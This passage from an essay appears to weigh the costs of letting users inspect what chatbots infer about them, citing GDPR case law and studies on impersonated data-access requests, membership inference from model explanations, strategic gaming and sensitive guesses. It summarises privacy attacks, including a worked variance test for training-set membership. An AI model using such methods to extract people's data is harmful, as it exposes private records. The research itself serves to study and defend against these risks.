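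The right to an explanation probably doesn't cover a suggestion to have lentils for dinner, since the suggestion has no legal or similarly significant effect. It is less clear whether the right applies when a chatbot gives career advice based on an assumption about the user's gender, or suggests a recipe with nuts to someone with an allergy. The effects could be serious, but the user makes the final choice. In SCHUFA, the CJEU considered a case where one company drew strongly on another's score. It has not decided whether the same reasoning applies when people draw strongly on a chatbot's advice about themselves.

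User embeddings are harder to show people than written notes. An embedding stored under someone's account relates to that person, so there is a strong case that it is personal data. But the GDPR requires the information people receive to be intelligible, and a copy of several hundred unlabelled numbers hardly would be. A company could translate the embedding into named patterns, but the CJEU has not ruled on whether it must, or on how accurate the translation would have to be.

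It is hardest to say whether the law covers assumptions held only in a model's activations. They arguably count as personal data, because the GDPR's definition covers any information about an identifiable person, in any form, and these assumptions can affect how the system treats someone. The argument against including them is that the company has no readable record of them and may no longer have the activations when a request arrives. Under the GDPR, companies also should not keep personal data solely to answer possible requests.

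If a company runs a probe and stores "probably female, 88%" under someone's account, the result is much easier to classify because it is a written inference, like the examiner's comments in Nowak. The CJEU has not decided whether a user can require the company to run the probe. A duty to do so would let people see assumptions that are now hidden, but it would also make companies record guesses about health, religion or sexuality that they might otherwise never have written down.

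## What it costs to open a user model

When a company records its guesses about people in a form they can read, others may be able to read those guesses too. An open user model can also help people cheat, overwhelm them with detail or reveal something they didn't want to know. These problems are in addition to lost accuracy, disputes over trade secrets and honest mistakes in correcting the model.

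### Exposure to other people

Someone who picked up a user's unlocked phone would need hours to read a year of chats, but only a minute to read a memory summary. The summary might also contain conclusions that the user never typed, some of them about health.

An intruder may not need the phone, because European law entitles people to a copy of their data on request. Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, tested whether a stranger could obtain someone else's copy. Casey Knerr agreed to play the victim, and James Pavur wrote to about 150 organisations in her name from a new Gmail address. He started with only her full name, email addresses and phone number, which a stranger could find or guess. He asked each organisation for everything it held on her and mentioned the one-month legal deadline. He offered proof of identity only through a secure online portal, which many smaller businesses don't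 have.

It turned out that 83 of the organisations held data about Knerr. Pavur's slides for a 2019 talk, also called *GDPArrrrr*, give their final responses:

| Response | Share of the 83 |
|---|---|
| Sent the data without checking identity | **24%** |
| Accepted proof that is easy to steal or forge | 16% |
| Required strong proof | 39% |
| Ignored the request | 13% |
| Said they had no data | 5% |
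| Deleted her account | 3% |

About 20 organisations sent Knerr's data to someone who had not proved their identity, and an attacker willing to forge documents might have succeeded with 40% of organisations. One British rail company asked for a copy of her passport but accepted a postmarked envelope instead. The replies included her US Social Security number and ten digits of her credit card number. A security firm she had never heard of sent old passwords, which still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including one at an online bank.

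The experiment had one victim and a loosely chosen set of organisations, so 24% is only a rough guide. Impersonation also worked in later tests. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on data rights, reports that impersonators using a lookalike email address succeeded about 30% to 70% of the time. In *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), 19 organisations disclosed data to a false requester, and at least ten had noticed that the email address didn't match.

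Requiring people to log in would have stopped this attack, and chatbot companies can usually do so because their users have accounts. But a login doesn't keep out a partner who knows the password. The people a data broker profiles have no accounts with it, so it may ask for a passport instead. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) points out that such checks give the company even more personal data.

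### Explanations that leak other people's data

An explanation of one person's result can reveal something about the people whose data trained the model. If a clinic trained a model only on its own patients, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the training data would know that the neighbour had been a patient there.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that give each piece of input a number φ, showing how much a small change in it would move the prediction. Training tends to make a model confident about the examples it learns from, so small changes to those examples have little effect and the numbers stay close to zero. For a new record, they are often larger and more uneven. An attacker who already has the neighbour's record can therefore ask for an explanation and calculate

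variance = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

where μ is the average of the φ's. Suppose one record gets the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and another gets 0.9, −0.6 and 0.3. Their variances are 0.02 and 1.14. With a cut-off of 0.5, the attacker would guess that the first record was in the training data and the second wasn't.

The attack worked on models trained on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. These models had partly memorised their training data. The hospital model was 98% accurate on its training records and 52% accurate on new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on two simpler datasets where the model was about equally accurate on training records and new ones, and it also failed on images.

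Averaging the explanation over many slightly altered copies of the record blocked the attack. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the copies being unrealistic, but unrealistic copies can also make the explanation less faithful to the model.

Explanations that show actual training examples are far riskier. When the researchers used influence functions to choose the examples, an attacker could reconstruct almost the whole training set for some kinds of data. Unusual records have more influence, so members of minorities were at higher risk. A company's engineers can use influence estimates to trace an error, but they shouldn't show users the records they find.

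*DeepLeak* (2026) describes later attacks that infer sensitive attributes, such as race and gender, from explanations. One defence is differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any single record can affect what a company releases.

### When people gain from a flattering profile

An accurate profile helps a person who wants good recipes or music recommendations, but someone applying for a loan or a job may benefit more from a flattering one. The same profile can serve both purposes. For example, a pupil has good reason to correct a tutor's estimate of her honestly while she is practising, but less reason if that estimate becomes her grade.

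*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. If parents find out, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads, which raises the count without changing the child's ability.

In their model, the school publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to accepted applicants and −1 to rejected ones. A family with true characteristics x can present itself as Δ(x), at a cost c. The two payoffs are

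school's payoff = probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

family's payoff = f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

where h(x) is the right decision for the family's *original* characteristics. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 1 − (−1) = 2, so a family changes its signal only if doing so costs less than 2.

Suppose the right decision is to accept families who had at least 100 books before they heard about the rule, and each extra book costs 0.04. The school could ask for 100 books or, expecting families to buy more, for 149:

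| Books at first | Right decision | If the school asks for 100 | If the school asks for 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Reject | Buying 60 would cost 2.40; rejected | Buying 109 would cost 4.36; rejected |
| 60 | Reject | Buys 40 for 1.60; **accepted** | Buying 89 would cost 3.56; rejected |
| 100 | Accept | Accepted | Buys 49 for 1.96; accepted |
| 150 | Accept | Accepted | Accepted |

The higher requirement produces the right decision for all four families, but the third now has to buy 49 useless books to get a place it deserved anyway. The school also needs a good estimate of what cheating costs. In a simulation from *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), gaming reduced a classifier's accuracy from 81% to about 54% (chance was 50%). A classifier that correctly anticipated the gaming reached about 80%.

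Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app imitated apps that lend money based on phone use, and offered people money for appearing to be, for instance, high earners. Some people knew only what the app was designed to predict. Others saw the formula in everyday language, with sliders that showed how changing their behaviour would change the payment.

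Revealing the formula made ordinary models perform 23% worse on average, and models designed to withstand gaming about 8% worse. The models designed to withstand gaming relied less on behaviour that is easy to fake. For example, it is easier to send more texts than to get other people to call more often.

The loss also depends on what the model predicts. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a revised version of the study, estimates in its appendix that revealing an ordinary formula for predicting income would raise its typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, while the robust formula's error would rise only from $3.58 to $3.59. For formulas that predicted intelligence, revealing the formula made almost no difference with either method.

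Keeping the rule secret is an incomplete defence, because people act on what they think the rule is. The University of St. Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* describes 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves differently when they believe an AI is assessing their job application. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), they try to seem more analytical and less intuitive because they think AI values that. An employer could therefore get distorted applications even if it never revealed its rule.

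People also adapt their behaviour when the only reward is better recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), about 47% of users clearly reported doing this on platforms they use. Some did it to help the algorithm, and others to hide information from it. An editable profile might reduce the need for such tactics, since a person could write "don't recommend anything about this".

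A false entry can also be a response to unfair treatment. The woman who set her gender to male in TalkTuner was gaming the chatbot, but the chatbot was at fault for giving her worse answers before she did.

A company can let people see a profile without letting every edit affect a decision. A music service can accept whatever listeners say about their taste, while a lender can show customers their files but ask for proof before changing an income figure. This is easier when the system records whether each item was stated by the user, observed or verified. Openness does good when people change their profile by changing the fact behind it, which sometimes happens. For example, a pupil who learns that practising fractions will raise her skill bar may practise them more.

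### Too much detail or too little

People are unlikely to read very long profiles carefully, such as those that models built up in the pilot by Sun and colleagues. A short summary is easier to read but can leave out the wrong entries. If a profile has 120 entries, six of them wrong, and the summary shows 12 chosen at random, there is about a 52% chance that it shows none of the wrong ones.

The usual compromise is *progressive disclosure*, in which the first screen shows a few entries and the user can open each one to see more. TalkTuner showed only its top prediction for each attribute and put the alternatives behind a drop-down arrow. Huang and colleagues, who proposed Latent Mirror, recommend the same approach, with the amount of detail depending on whether the user is an engineer or someone asking for relationship advice.

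The case for layered displays rests more on common sense than on evidence. The TalkTuner study compared a dashboard with no dashboard, but did not compare a layered display with one that showed everything. Kulesza and colleagues found that a fuller explanation didn't put people off, but their explanation was a 15-minute lesson, which is very different from a list of 120 entries. Planting errors in people's profiles and testing both kinds of display would show which one helps people find more of the errors.

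People in the Kenya experiment's focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the researchers wrote "3 shillings per 10 texts" instead of "0.3 shillings per text". The fall in accuracy suggests that many participants understood the formulas well enough to exploit them. This is some evidence that making a single rule easier to read can also make it easier to game.

If a profile must have layers, the first should contain the entries that affect the user most. "Vegan" belongs there if the assistant uses it to choose dinner every night, regardless of how confident the assistant is that the entry is correct. A preference for short answers could go further down, because the user will notice quickly if it is wrong.

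### Guesses that people may not want to see

In the Latent Mirror example, an assistant guesses from a symptom that a user is chronically ill and changes its recipes to suit. The company could show the user this guess, use it without showing it, or prevent the assistant from storing it.

The argument for showing users a chatbot's guesses about them is that those guesses already affect them. One TalkTuner participant told Chen and colleagues that if the chatbot always had a model of her, she would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden. But seeing a guess can hurt. Another participant imagined a man whose friends tease him by calling him a woman, and who then finds that the chatbot has classified him as one.

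A guess that someone has a rare illness will also usually be wrong, even if the system is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have the illness, and the system flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 16 people and wrongly flag 49, so about three-quarters of the people who saw the guess would be alarmed about an illness they don't have.

Hiding the guess would spare those 49 people the alarm, but they would still get recipes meant for ill people, without knowing why. If a company thinks a guess is too unreliable to show, it has little justification for acting on it, so the better default is not to store the guess.

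The best argument for guessing a user's diagnosis is that it might lead them to see a doctor. An assistant can suggest that when the user mentions a symptom, and point to what they said, without saving a diagnosis. It can also save health facts that the user deliberately provides, such as a nut allergy, since a ban on all health information would make the assistant less safe.

Asking permission to use a sensitive memory can itself be an unwelcome reminder. In their study of AI companions, Guo and colleagues describe a test in which a user wanted to celebrate after an exam. The model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and worries about failing, which brought them up again. The researchers recommend questions that are easy to decline and don't reveal the remembered information. They also argue that a user's request not to mention something doesn't give the companion permission to use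 it silently.

A company can't easily promise that its model will never make a sensitive guess about a user, because the model may form one in its activations each time it reads a conversation. Telling the model to ignore a memory doesn't guarantee that it will. Guo and colleagues note that reliably excluding information requires a separate step to remove it before the model writes its answer. Even then, the model could make the same guess from the user's latest message. If a guess keeps affecting the answers and the company can't prevent it, the case for letting the user see it is much stronger.

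### How the costs compare

The drawbacks of opening a user model depend on how people inspect it and what the system uses it for. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above, because no study has compared all these methods directly.

| Method of inspection | Exposure to others | Gaming | Detail and readability | Unwelcome knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence lists | High, because they keep the original evidence beside the conclusions | High if people can see the rule and gain from a flattering result | Complete, but long | Moderate; a list may bring back old mistakes |
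| Plain-language profiles | Moderate; short, but quick for an intruder to read | High if edits affect a loan, grade or job | Easy to read, but may omit what matters | Moderate; depends on what the writer infers |
| Assistants' memory pages | High, because they gather details from many chats and apps | Low while memory only serves the user | Summaries omit details; full lists grow long | High if they include health or relationships |
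| Probes | Low if the readings are temporary, higher if the company stores them | Low in ordinary chats, high if the readings affect a decision | Easy to read, but limited to chosen attributes | High for attributes such as gender or income |
| Decoders | High if the company stores the answers, because they put hidden guesses into words | Low in ordinary chats, high if the answers affect a decision | Flexible, but the user must know what to ask | Very high, because a decoder may invent a sensitive guess |
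| Claim-by-claim audits | Moderate; the checker needs the person's messages | Low, unless people plant false evidence | Precise, but slow to read | Moderate; they reveal stereotypes and invented claims |
| Tracing tests | High if engineers read private chats or users see training examples | Moderate; they reveal which signals matter | Often need an expert to interpret | Low when they investigate an error the user reported |
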